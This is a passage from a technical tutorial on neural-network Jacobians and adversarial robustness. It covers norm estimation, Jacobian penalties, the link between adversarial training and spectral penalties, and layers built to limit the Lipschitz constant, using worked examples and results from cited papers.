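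The squared Frobenius norm of J is the sum of the squared lengths of its rows, so computing it exactly takes one backward pass per output. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it with fewer passes. For a model with C outputs, they draw a random unit vector v in the C-dimensional output space, compute Jᵀv with one backward pass, and multiply the squared length of Jᵀv by C. The average of this estimate over all directions v is exactly the squared Frobenius norm.

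For the example matrix, C is 2 and the true value is 10. With v = (1, 1)/√2, the product has a squared length of 9, so the estimate is 18. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the squared length is 1, so the estimate is 2. The two estimates average to exactly 10 because averaging over any full set of perpendicular unit vectors in the output space gives the true value.

The factor C is easy to leave out. Equation 8 in the paper by Hoffman and colleagues omits it, although their Algorithm 1 includes it. For a ten-class model, code written from the equation would give a squared norm that is a tenth of its correct value. One should also average the squared estimates before taking the square root. If the squared estimates are 18 and 2, averaging their square roots gives 2.83, whereas the true norm is 3.16, the square root of their mean.

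Hoffman and colleagues also derive the variance of a single estimate. The variance is 32 for the example matrix, so the standard deviation is 5.7, compared with a true value of 10. By their formula, the estimate is exact when all C singular values are equal and noisiest when only one of them is non-zero. With ten outputs, the standard deviation can reach 1.22 times the true value.

This is accurate enough for an average over many images. With one random vector for each of 10,000 images whose norms are similar, the error in the mean would be at most about 1.2%. Picking out the most sensitive image requires a more accurate estimate for each image. In the noisiest case, reducing the standard error for one image to 5% would take 600 random vectors, while ten perpendicular vectors give the exact value.

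### Other norms

Roth and colleagues generalise power iteration to an attacker who may change every input by up to a fixed amount. Step 3 now replaces each entry of Jᵀu with 1 or −1 according to its sign, instead of dividing Jᵀu by its length. For the example matrix, starting from (1, 0) leads to v = (1, 1) and an estimate of 4.24, which is correct and matches the earlier figure of 0.42 for changes of up to 0.1. Starting from (1, −1), v never changes and the estimate is 1.41, a third of the true value. Unlike ordinary power iteration, this method can get stuck even when the start is not perpendicular to the top singular vector, so it is worth trying several starts.

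*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) studies a norm for which this kind of iteration fails more often. The two-to-infinity norm of a matrix is the length of its longest row. They write the Jacobian with one row per input, so in the notation used here the norm is the length of the longest column of J, which corresponds to the input that most influences the outputs. They show that the generalised power iteration returns 1 instead of 2 in at least 29.5% of random starts on the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1).

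Their own algorithm, TwINEst, works in three stages:

1. Fill a vector x with random entries of 1 and −1, one per input. Compute JᵀJx and multiply it entry by entry with x.
2. Average the results over many random vectors. The average for each input approaches the squared length of its column, because the contributions from the other columns cancel out.
3. Pick the input with the highest average and compute the length of its column exactly, with a single forward pass.

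On the example matrix, x = (1, 1) gives (9, 9) and x = (1, −1) gives (1, 1), which average to the correct (5, 5). Taking the square root after only the first vector would give 3. The third stage returns √5 ≈ 2.236 even after that single vector, because both columns have this length. In general, the algorithm may pick the wrong column, and the number of random vectors it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two largest squared column lengths. A refined version, TWINEst++, computes the dominant part of JᵀJ separately, and the number of vectors it needs grows only with the inverse of the gap.

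Tsyganov and colleagues tested the methods on the Jacobian of a WideResNet, an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and 100 outputs. TwINEst++ converged much faster than the alternatives, and the generalised power iteration did not converge. However, 100 backward passes would compute this Jacobian exactly, so the algorithm is of little use for measuring this network. It is more useful when the model has many outputs, or during training, where a rough estimate from a few products may be enough.

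### Points without a derivative

*Three ways to differentiate ReLU* explains that a line that touches the graph of a ReLU at its kink without crossing it can have any slope from 0 to 1. PyTorch uses 0 because its general rule, given in *Autograd mechanics*, is to use the slope of smallest magnitude in such cases.

A random input almost never lands exactly on a kink, but real images can. If a patch of an image is black (all zeros) and the first layer adds no constant, the ReLUs that take input only from that patch receive exactly zero. The software then sets the derivative through these ReLUs to zero, although brightening a pixel in the patch could switch some of them on. A simple check is to add tiny random noise to the image and compute the singular values again.

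Roth and colleagues note that a ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space. Its Jacobian is therefore constant within each region but can jump at the border between regions, so the singular values at an image close to a border may be much smaller than those at nearby points.

### What to report

A report should give the distribution over held-out inputs, for example the median, 99th percentile and maximum, and not just the mean. Training images are a poor choice because networks tend to be less sensitive near them, as Novak and colleagues found. The maximum can only rise as the tester adds more inputs, so it means little without the number of inputs. The report should also name the output and the norm, include the margins, and state how many rounds of power iteration the tester ran.

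Input scaling can change the measured singular values severalfold. Hoffman and colleagues subtract 0.1307 from the MNIST pixel values and divide by 0.3081 before the image enters the network, so a singular value of 1 with respect to the processed image becomes about 3.25 with respect to the original pixels. For CIFAR-10 they subtract 0.5 from the pixel values and double the result, so the factor is 2. For ImageNet they divide each colour channel by a slightly different number, so no single factor converts the result exactly. The safest approach is to treat this preprocessing as part of the model and differentiate with respect to the original pixels.

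In training mode, dropout switches off random units, so each forward run has a different Jacobian and power iteration may multiply by a new matrix in every round. Batch normalisation in this mode rescales each image's values using statistics from the whole batch, so one image's output depends on the others. PyTorch recommends switching the model to evaluation mode for testing, which turns off dropout and fixes the normalisation statistics. Derivatives are still available in evaluation mode, but PyTorch's separate "no-grad" and "inference" modes do not record the steps that a backward pass needs.

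### Sampled inputs give only a lower bound

The Lipschitz constant L of a region is at least as large as every singular value in it, so the largest singular value found at a sample of points is only a lower bound on L. (It can exceed L if a sampled point lies at a kink, where the software may return too steep a slope.) The bound may be very loose. For example, suppose a function of one input between 0 and 1 is flat except on a stretch of length 0.001, where its slope is 100. A thousand random points all miss the steep stretch with a probability of 37%, in which case the test would give an estimate of zero for L instead of 100.

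An engineer can find steeper points by moving each sampled input in the direction that increases the Jacobian's largest singular value, but the largest value found is still a lower bound on L. Using it as L in r = m/(√2 L) gives a radius that may be too large, so the radius is not certified. A certificate needs an upper bound on L, proved for every point in the region.

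## Reducing the singular values with a training penalty

If the singular values of a model's Jacobian are too large, an engineer can retrain the model with a Jacobian penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with a norm of the Jacobian. Training then balances fitting the labels against keeping the Jacobian small at the training inputs.

### The joint loss and its gradient

Hoffman and colleagues train their models to minimise

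joint loss = L + (λ/2) × (average of ‖J(x)‖² over the batch)

Here L is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖J(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian at training input x. A batch is the group of examples that the optimiser uses for one update. For a linear model f(x) = Wx, the Jacobian is W, so the penalty is the same as weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. In a deeper network the two penalties differ, because the effect of one weight on J depends on the weights in the other layers.

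The optimiser needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. Since the penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the input, the software must differentiate twice. Take the model f(x) = wx² with w = 3 and x = 1. Differentiating f with respect to x gives J = 2wx = 6, so the penalty, half the squared norm of J, is 18. Differentiating the penalty with respect to w gives J × 2x = 12, which is positive, so a smaller w would reduce the penalty. In a real network, the software records the steps of the first backward pass and then differentiates through them, which takes extra time and memory.

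In ReLU networks, the penalty gives no gradient to the biases (the constants that each layer adds), although the ordinary loss still changes them. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1 and stays the same under tiny changes, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The penalty's gradient therefore does not reflect how switching ReLUs on or off could reduce J, and the biases can affect J only through such switching. The same conclusion follows from a formula that Hoffman and colleagues derive for the penalty's gradient in fully connected networks, since every term for the biases contains the second derivative of the activation function.

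### From the loss gradient to the whole Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to Drucker and LeCun, who introduced double backpropagation in 1991. Double backpropagation penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Drucker and LeCun used it to improve accuracy on unseen data rather than resistance to attacks. For the cross-entropy loss, this gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Computing it takes one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes.

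The factor p − y is close to zero wherever the model is confident and correct, so this penalty can be small even when the singular values are large. Penalising the whole Jacobian avoids this problem. Contractive autoencoders, which learn compressed descriptions of data, already applied this kind of penalty to their encoders. Gu and Rigazio proposed it in 2014 as a defence against attacks, but penalised each layer's Jacobian instead to reduce computation. Sokolić and co-authors implemented the full penalty in 2017 with one backward pass per class, and used the layer-wise version when there were many classes.

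In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) compared the two kinds of penalty on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They attacked each network with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. A higher score means DeepFool needed larger perturbations.

| Training method | Test accuracy | DeepFool score (× 10⁻²) |
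|---|---|---|
| Loss-gradient penalty | 62.55% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training | 60.67% | 1.23 |
| Jacobian penalty | 59.20% | 1.55 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 60.38% | 3.34 |

Adversarial training means training the model on adversarially perturbed versions of the training images. Combining it with the Jacobian penalty gave more than twice the score of either method alone. The loss-gradient penalty gave the best accuracy but the lowest score. Jakubovitz and Giryes left out Cross-Lipschitz regularisation because its running time was unreasonable with 100 classes. It penalises the slopes of the differences between logits, which determine the margin, but 100 classes have 4,950 pairs of logits.

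### One random vector per image

Hoffman and colleagues made the full penalty practical to compute by using the random-vector estimate of the Frobenius norm from the previous section, which Varga and co-authors had also used in 2017. They draw one random vector v for each image in the batch, take its dot product with that image's logits, and add up the results. A single backward pass from this sum gives Jᵀv for every image, provided no image's logits depend on the other images. They then add λ/2 times the average estimate to the ordinary loss and differentiate the total with respect to the weights.

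Single estimates are noisy, but with ten classes, averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces even the largest standard deviation to about 12% of the true value. Because the estimate is correct on average, the remaining errors tend to cancel over many training steps. On MNIST, training with one random vector, with three, and with the exact norm gave nearly identical accuracies and Jacobian norms. Code that omits the factor C from the estimate needs a larger λ for the same effect, so a λ value from one program may not suit another.

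For a small convolutional network on MNIST, training with one random vector took about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The largest observed increase was about twofold, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### What the penalty did to the norm and the accuracy

The table shows the team's results for small convolutional networks, with accuracy in per cent and the Frobenius norm measured on test images. The team chose λ = 0.01 based on accuracy on clean and noisy MNIST images, then used it on CIFAR-10 without further tuning.

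| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced the norm about thirtyfold on MNIST without lowering accuracy, and by nearly as much on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Weight decay alone reduced the norm sevenfold on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, dropout gave the highest accuracy and the highest norm, so a model can generalise well to ordinary test images and still be very sensitive to small changes in its input.

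The penalty had little effect on accuracy in two harder tests. With only ten training images per digit, it raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5%, which is within the margin of error, while all three methods together reached 86.3%. When the network trained on MNIST was tested on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, while weight decay reached 83.3% and all three methods together reached 85.7%.

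Hoffman and colleagues interpret the fall in the Jacobian norm as a sign that the margins around the predictions had grown. But the norm also falls when the logits shrink, so its fall alone cannot establish that the margins grew. Their tests with noise and attacks are better evidence, because whether a prediction is correct does not depend on the scale of the logits.

### Noise, attacks and the coefficient

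For the noise test, the team added independent random noise to every pixel of the MNIST test images. The network trained with the Jacobian penalty kept its accuracy better than those trained with weight decay or dropout. The team then used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that raise the loss while staying within a permitted distance of the original image. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches more thoroughly for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Under both attacks, the Jacobian penalty alone did better on MNIST than adversarial training alone.

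That adversarial training was weak, though, because it used perturbations from a single gradient step and changed each pixel by at most 0.01, whereas the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) used a stronger version, with seven-step attacks during training. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, double backpropagation was less robust than the paper's own method, which trains the Jacobian to resemble a natural image. That method was less robust against PGD than the seven-step adversarial training. Double backpropagation penalizes only the loss gradient, which is a weaker penalty than one on the whole Jacobian, so this result doesn't show how Hoffman and colleagues' method would have compared.

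Their own results on CIFAR-10 were good for noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack but mixed for strong PGD attacks when they combined the penalty with adversarial training. They suspect that the mixed results come from PGD, which overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial image. On ImageNet, in a single preliminary run per setting, the penalty improved robustness to attacks but made no visible difference to robustness to random noise. They guess that the network was already robust to such noise.

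The team also varied λ and found that larger values generally made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. The penalty could typically double the distance at which an attack succeeded before clean accuracy fell much. For ImageNet they tried values from 0.0001 to 0.001, well below the 0.01 they used elsewhere. The same λ can have different effects on different datasets because the squared Frobenius norm sums over 1,000 rows for ImageNet and only ten for MNIST.

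*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) also tested the penalty on MNIST, where it reduced the gap between a model's robustness to attacks on training images and on new ones. The experiments used the Frobenius norm against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and an ℓ₁ norm, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, against perturbations that change every pixel by a limited amount.

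### How the choice of norm changes an update

Penalising different norms reduces the singular values in different ways. The table shows how one gradient descent step of size 0.1 on half the squared norm changes the example matrix, whose singular values are 3 and 1. This assumes that the optimiser can change the entries of J directly, as it can for a linear model.

| Norm in the penalty | What the step does | New singular values |
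|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | shrinks every entry by 10% | 2.70 and 0.90 |
| Spectral | shrinks only the largest singular value by 10% | 2.70 and 1.00 |
| Two-to-infinity | shrinks the longest column by 10% | 2.86 and 0.95 |

Both columns of the example matrix have the same length, so the last row shows the case where the optimiser selects one of them. The Frobenius penalty reduces sensitivity in every direction, including directions the model may need to tell classes apart. The spectral penalty acts only on the most sensitive direction until the two largest singular values are equal.

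To apply a spectral penalty, the software first finds the top singular vectors u and v by power iteration. The largest singular value is then uᵀJv, which the software can differentiate with respect to the weights while treating u and v as constants. This is valid because u and v maximise uᵀJv, so small changes in them have no first-order effect on it. Roth and colleagues train networks this way. Johansson and co-authors also target the largest singular value of the Jacobian itself, using exact spectral norm regularisation, but they warn that the protection a Jacobian penalty appears to give can be misleading.

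"Exact" here distinguishes the method from those that penalise an upper bound. The largest singular value of J is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values, and Yoshida and Miyato penalise the squares of the layers' values. This takes less computation because the weights, unlike J, are the same for every image. But the bound may be much higher than the largest singular value of J. For example, one layer could multiply the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer could do the reverse. The network would then return its input unchanged, so the largest singular value of J would be 1, but the bound would be 10 × 10 = 100.

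### Replacing the second derivative with a difference

Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty avoids differentiating twice. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and dividing it by its length gives a direction d, which the software then treats as a constant. The penalty is the square of

(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h

where ℓ is the loss at an input and h is a small number. For small h, this is close to the length of the loss gradient. It contains only two ordinary loss values, so the software can differentiate it with respect to the weights by standard backpropagation, and doesn't need to record the first backward pass. The price is an extra evaluation of the network and an approximation error. For ℓ(x) = x²/2 at x = 1, a step of h = 0.1 gives 1.05 instead of the correct slope of 1. A much smaller h can cause rounding errors.

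The same method works for the spectral penalty. Roth and colleagues compute the top singular vector v and penalise the squared distance between f(x + εv) and f(x). For a ReLU network, this distance squared is exactly ε² times the square of the top singular value, as long as x + εv lies in the same linear region as x. They found this version slightly more numerically stable than the direct one.

### Penalising the most influential input

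Tsyganov and colleagues penalise the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of the Jacobian's longest column. Each training step therefore reduces the influence of the input that affects the logits most. They expected this to work better than the usual norms because there are far more pixels than classes, and the length of the longest column, unlike the Frobenius norm, need not grow with the number of pixels.

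They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on TinyImageNet under a PGD attack, averaged over three runs, and the number of Jacobian products each penalty needed. The infinity norm is based on sums of absolute derivatives.

| Penalty | Jacobian products | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% ± 0.1 |
| Frobenius | 1 | 20.7% ± 0.5 |
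| Spectral | 3, one after another | 20.0% ± 0.5 |
| Infinity | 3, one after another | 19.7% ± 1.0 |
| Two-to-infinity | 5, four of them in parallel | 23.4% ± 0.7 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same attack was 11.7% without a penalty, 11.3% with the spectral penalty and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity penalty. When the team applied its penalty only once every 50 steps, training took hardly any longer than without it, and accuracy on clean images still improved by up to one point.

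The improvement of about three points appeared on both datasets, but the attack was weak. It took only two steps and could change each pixel by at most 2/255, so the results do not show how the networks would perform against stronger attacks. The Frobenius and spectral penalties hardly helped, which is odd given the results of Hoffman and colleagues and of Roth and colleagues. Their coefficients may have been too small. On CIFAR-100, the networks with these two penalties were as accurate on clean images as the network without a penalty (75.7% against 75.5%), whereas Roth and colleagues accepted a loss of about nine points on CIFAR-10 for their spectral penalty. A fairer comparison would plot robustness against clean accuracy for a range of coefficients.

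The experiment also shows that the choice between the Frobenius and spectral norms matters in a real network. In the CIFAR-100 network trained without a penalty, the squared Frobenius norm was about 32 times the squared spectral norm, so the Frobenius norm was nearly six times the largest singular value. Most of a Frobenius penalty would therefore come from directions other than the worst one.

### Penalising each layer separately

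*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) returns to the layer-wise approach. Its penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's own Jacobian, averaged over the layers. For each layer, this squared norm is the sum of φ′(zᵢ)² × ‖Wᵢ‖² over the units i, where φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of the unit's activation function at its current input and Wᵢ is its row of weights. The penalty needs no backward pass to the input, and Martnishn implements it with a short helper function and one extra line in the training loop.

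The norm of the whole Jacobian is at most the product of the layers' norms, so it is small if every layer's norm is small. But a penalty on the layers' norms may be large even for a harmless network. The two-layer network described above leaves its input unchanged, yet each layer has a squared norm of about 100. Hoffman and colleagues object to layer-wise penalties because such penalties restrict the model more than a penalty on the whole Jacobian does.

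Martnishn trained 960 networks, covering four activation functions, six training methods, eight datasets and five random seeds. The average accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation (which limits each layer's largest singular value), and 76.27% with no regularisation. The penalty's advantage over no regularisation was statistically significant, but its advantages over dropout and spectral normalisation were not (p = 0.19 and 0.18).

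The experiments provide little evidence of robustness to input changes. The largest gain, 1.29 points over the average of the other methods, was on MNIST with 40% of the training labels corrupted, which tests resistance to wrong labels. On heart recordings with heavy noise in the signal itself, the gain was 0.07 points. Martnishn also reports that accuracy fell less from clean to noisy data with the penalty (3.1%) than without it (3.8%), but the clean and noisy groups contain different datasets. For example, wine ratings appear only in the clean group and Yelp reviews only in the noisy one. All the networks had only two or three hidden layers. None was tested with adversarial attacks, and Martnishn cautions against applying the findings to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

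### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Under certain conditions, adversarial training has the same effect as a spectral penalty, although it never computes a singular value. Roth and colleagues prove this for networks made of linear layers and ReLUs. In the Euclidean case, their version of adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the largest distance that a perturbation of length ε can move the logits. The proof also assumes that the perturbations are small enough to stay in the region around x where the network is exactly linear, and that the attack takes very large steps, returning to the permitted distance after each one.

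The argument goes as follows:

1. Inside the linear region, f(x + e) − f(x) = Je, so the attack is looking for the perturbation e that makes Je longest.
2. The length of Je increases fastest in the direction Jᵀu, where u is Je divided by its length.
3. A very large step in this direction swamps the previous e. After the attack rescales the result to length ε, the new perturbation is simply ε times the direction of Jᵀu.
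4. Computing Je, rescaling it, and multiplying by Jᵀ is one round of power iteration. Repeating the attack step therefore turns e towards the top singular vector.
5. At that vector the logits move by εσ₁, so the attack adds λεσ₁ to the loss. This is a penalty on the largest singular value with coefficient λε.

For the example matrix with ε = 0.1, an attack that starts along (1, 0) therefore moves the output by 0.1 times each power-iteration estimate from the previous section in turn. With more iterations, the movement approaches εσ₁ = 0.3.

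The theorem also covers other ways of measuring distance. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the corresponding penalty applies to the largest output change the attack can cause. Computing this change exactly is NP-hard when it is measured by Euclidean length, so both the attack and the penalty use a good perturbation, not necessarily the best one.

Roth and colleagues use the theorem to explain why training against a single-step attack protects poorly against multi-step attacks. One step corresponds to one round of power iteration, which may end far from the top singular vector. They also expected a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a spectral one, because it controls the largest singular value only indirectly. Tsyganov and colleagues' comparison doesn't support this, since neither penalty clearly improved on training without a penalty.

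### What the experiments found

Roth and colleagues tested the connection on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network. They chose each penalty's strength so that the model would be about as accurate on clean images as the adversarially trained one. For the smaller network, clean accuracy was 93.5% with ordinary training, 83.6% with adversarial training, 84.6% with the spectral penalty and 81.5% with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' weights.

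They then computed all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian at 200 test images and at adversarially perturbed copies of them. Unlike the Jacobian of the logits, this one leaves out the final layer's weights. Adversarial training and the spectral penalty both made the singular values much smaller than ordinary training did, while the penalty on the layers' weights had almost no effect.

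Adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with those that had smaller singular values. This held for every training method, but not for a network with random weights. The adversarially trained networks and those trained with the spectral penalty were equally robust to ten-step attacks of increasing strength, and both were far more robust than the normally trained networks. The penalty on the layers' weights gave no substantial protection, even though it reduced accuracy on clean inputs the most.

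Matching the spectral penalty and adversarial training on clean accuracy makes the comparison of their robustness fairly convincing, although equal robustness does not prove that they train the same model. The spectral penalty takes about as much computation as adversarial training with the same number of steps, because each round of power iteration needs a forward and a backward product.

### Where the equivalence stops

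The theorem assumes an attack that moves the logits as far as possible, but adversarial training usually uses an attack that raises the cross-entropy loss. To first order, the worst perturbation for that loss points along Jᵀ(p − y), which need not be the top singular vector. In the example matrix, the singular value of 3 belongs to the direction that raises both logits equally, which leaves the loss unchanged. Training against an attack on the loss would therefore not directly penalize that singular value. Roth and colleagues used cross-entropy attacks in their experiments, so the strong alignment they found is an empirical result for their networks and does not follow from the theorem.

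The equivalence also weakens when perturbations cross into regions where the network has a different Jacobian. The perturbations used in practice often do, and the proof doesn't cover them. Roth and colleagues found that the equivalence was still a good approximation for networks trained with either method, because their outputs stayed close to linear over the whole range of perturbations used in training. The normally trained network was much less linear, and its largest singular value rose sharply a short distance from the test images. A penalty computed only from the Jacobian at the original image could miss such a rise.

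Both methods act mainly near the training data. Roth and colleagues measured how many ReLUs kept their state when they added noise to an input. Around test images, more ReLUs kept their state with either method than with ordinary training, but at random points in the input space the methods made no difference.

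## Limiting the singular values by construction

A Jacobian penalty lowers the singular values near the training inputs, but it doesn't guarantee a limit at any input. An engineer can guarantee a limit for every input by building the network from layers that each have a limit. Adding this guarantee after training is hard. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* points out that certifying an ordinarily trained network usually takes too much computation or is too imprecise, especially if the network is large.

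### The product of the layers' limits

If one layer at most triples the distance between any two inputs, and the next layer at most doubles it, the two together increase it at most sixfold. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm, because b cancels when we subtract one output from another. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is thus an upper bound on L for the whole network and on the largest singular value of its Jacobian at every input.

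This bound can be far too high, as in the earlier example of two layers that undo each other. ReLUs can loosen it too. Consider a network with one input, three ReLUs and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−10x) + 10 ReLU(x)

The first layer's weights are (10, −10, 1), with a spectral norm of √201 ≈ 14.2. The second layer's weights are (1, 1, 10), with a spectral norm of √102 ≈ 10.1. The product of these norms is about 143, but the slope of f is 20 for positive x and −10 for negative x, so L is only 20.

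The bound is loose partly because it includes ReLUs that are never on together. For positive x the second ReLU is off, and leaving it out lowers the bound to 101. The rest of the gap comes from poor alignment between the layers. The first layer most amplifies the signal to the first ReLU, while the second layer most amplifies the signal from the third. The product is exact only if each layer's most amplified output lies in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

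To bring the product down to 1, an engineer would have to shrink this function by a factor of 143. Its steepest slope would then be 0.14, about a seventh of the allowed maximum. In a deep network, such losses multiply across layers. Residual connections raise the bound further. Luo and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. If g has a constant of 1, a unit x + g(x) therefore has a bound of 2, and a chain of ten such units has a bound of 1,024.

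Orthogonal matrices avoid the alignment problem. They are square matrices whose singular values all equal 1, so they rotate or reflect any input without changing its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for a chain of such layers without activations.

### A penalty towards orthogonal weights

Cisse and co-authors introduced Parseval networks in 2017. For each layer, they add to the training loss a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. This term is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. For the example matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), all four entries of WᵀW − I are 4, so the squared norm is 64. The singular value 3 contributes (3² − 1)² = 64, and the singular value 1 contributes 0. Unlike a penalty on the spectral norm, this penalty also pushes singular values below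 1 up towards 1.

Brau and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone is one iteration of a known method for making a matrix orthogonal. Each iteration replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over three iterations, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A value of 3 would become −9 and then grow in magnitude without limit, so the method first scales the matrix down until no singular value exceeds 1.

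Parseval networks do not guarantee the limit. Every training step on the classification loss makes the weights less orthogonal, and there is time for only a few correcting rounds after each step. The small errors that remain multiply across layers. If each of 30 layers ends with a largest singular value of 1.02, the product is 1.81. The engineer can measure the layers after training and use the measured product in the certificate, but the certified radii will be smaller.

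A penalty based on sampled inputs gives even less assurance. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to training images and penalise the network wherever its output changes by more than L times the size of the noise. On MNIST, their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, while the models without the penalty failed almost completely. But they call this robustness empirical, not certified, because the network may exceed the limit at inputs they did not sample.

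### Weights that satisfy the limit for any parameters

A parameterised layer computes its weights from its trainable numbers using a fixed formula. These weights always satisfy the limit, so the optimiser can change the trainable numbers freely.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and co-authors introduced in 2018, divides W by its largest singular value. The example matrix becomes one with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), whose singular values are 1 and 1/3. Software usually estimates the divisor by power iteration, which slightly underestimates it, so the largest singular value of the result can exceed 1. Dividing the example matrix by the second-round estimate of 2.984 leaves a largest singular value of 1.005, and the same error in each of 32 layers would allow L to reach 1.19. A certificate computed with L = 1 could then give a radius 19% too large. Brau and colleagues note that a method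 that approaches the spectral norm from above avoids this problem.

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) use such an upper bound, dividing each column of W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW. For the example matrix, both sums are 5 + 4 = 9, so AOL divides both columns by 3, as exact spectral normalisation would.

Other formulas produce orthogonal matrices. The Cayley map and the exponential map both start from S = θ − θᵀ, where θ is a square matrix of trainable numbers:

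- Cayley map: W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹
- Exponential map: W = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

If θ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the Cayley map gives a rotation by 90 degrees, and the exponential map gives a rotation by one radian (about 57 degrees) in the opposite direction. Whatever the entries of θ, both maps produce matrices that preserve the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley map cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. It excludes those with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn in the plane.

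Adding a layer's input to its output can double the bound on its singular values from 1 to 2, so residual units need a different formula. The CPL layer, by Meunier and co-authors, keeps the bound at 1 by computing x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b), where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm of θ. Its Jacobian is I minus twice a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is therefore symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so none of its singular values exceeds 1.

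All these formulas guarantee the limit if the software computes them accurately enough. They slow training because the software must evaluate and differentiate each formula at every step. After training, the software can usually store the weights the formulas produce, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### An optimiser that stays on the orthogonal matrices

Another approach is to start with orthogonal weights and change the optimiser so that they remain orthogonal. Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, the gradient of the loss has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 1.05 and 0.95. Manifold optimisation takes a different step:

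1. It removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors. This leaves the matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
2. It multiplies W by the exponential of −0.1 times that matrix, which is a rotation by 0.05 radians.

The new W is still orthogonal, so this method also guarantees the limit in exact arithmetic. The layer is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and all the extra computation is in the update.

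Muon, an optimiser whose updates have singular values close to 1, gives a looser guarantee. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that, with weight decay λ, a layer's spectral norm never exceeds the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds at most about η to the norm, and these effects balance when the norm is about 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the limit is about 10 per layer, so the bound on the product of six layers' norms is about a million, which is too large for a useful certificate.

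*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares how well several methods keep a rescaled spectral norm at or below a target during training. Spectral normalisation and projection onto matrices with perpendicular columns of equal length met the target exactly. Weight decay and two methods of capping the singular values kept the norm below the target, but a method called spectral hammer did not keep it within the limit.

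### Why it helps to keep every singular value at 1

A cap on the largest singular value is enough for the guarantee, but it can make a deep network hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix in turn. After spectral normalisation, the example matrix shrinks a gradient along (1, −1) to a third of its length. Ten such layers shrink it by a factor of 59,049, so the early layers learn almost nothing from it. Orthogonal layers leave the gradient's length unchanged. For this reason, *LipSSD* (2026), which applies built-in limits to a network that locates objects in images, uses orthogonal layers instead of a simple cap.

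Activations can also weaken the gradient. A ReLU blocks it wherever the unit is off. Many networks built to limit the singular values use MinMax instead, which sorts the units in pairs, larger number first. This only reorders the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length.

### The difficulty with convolutions

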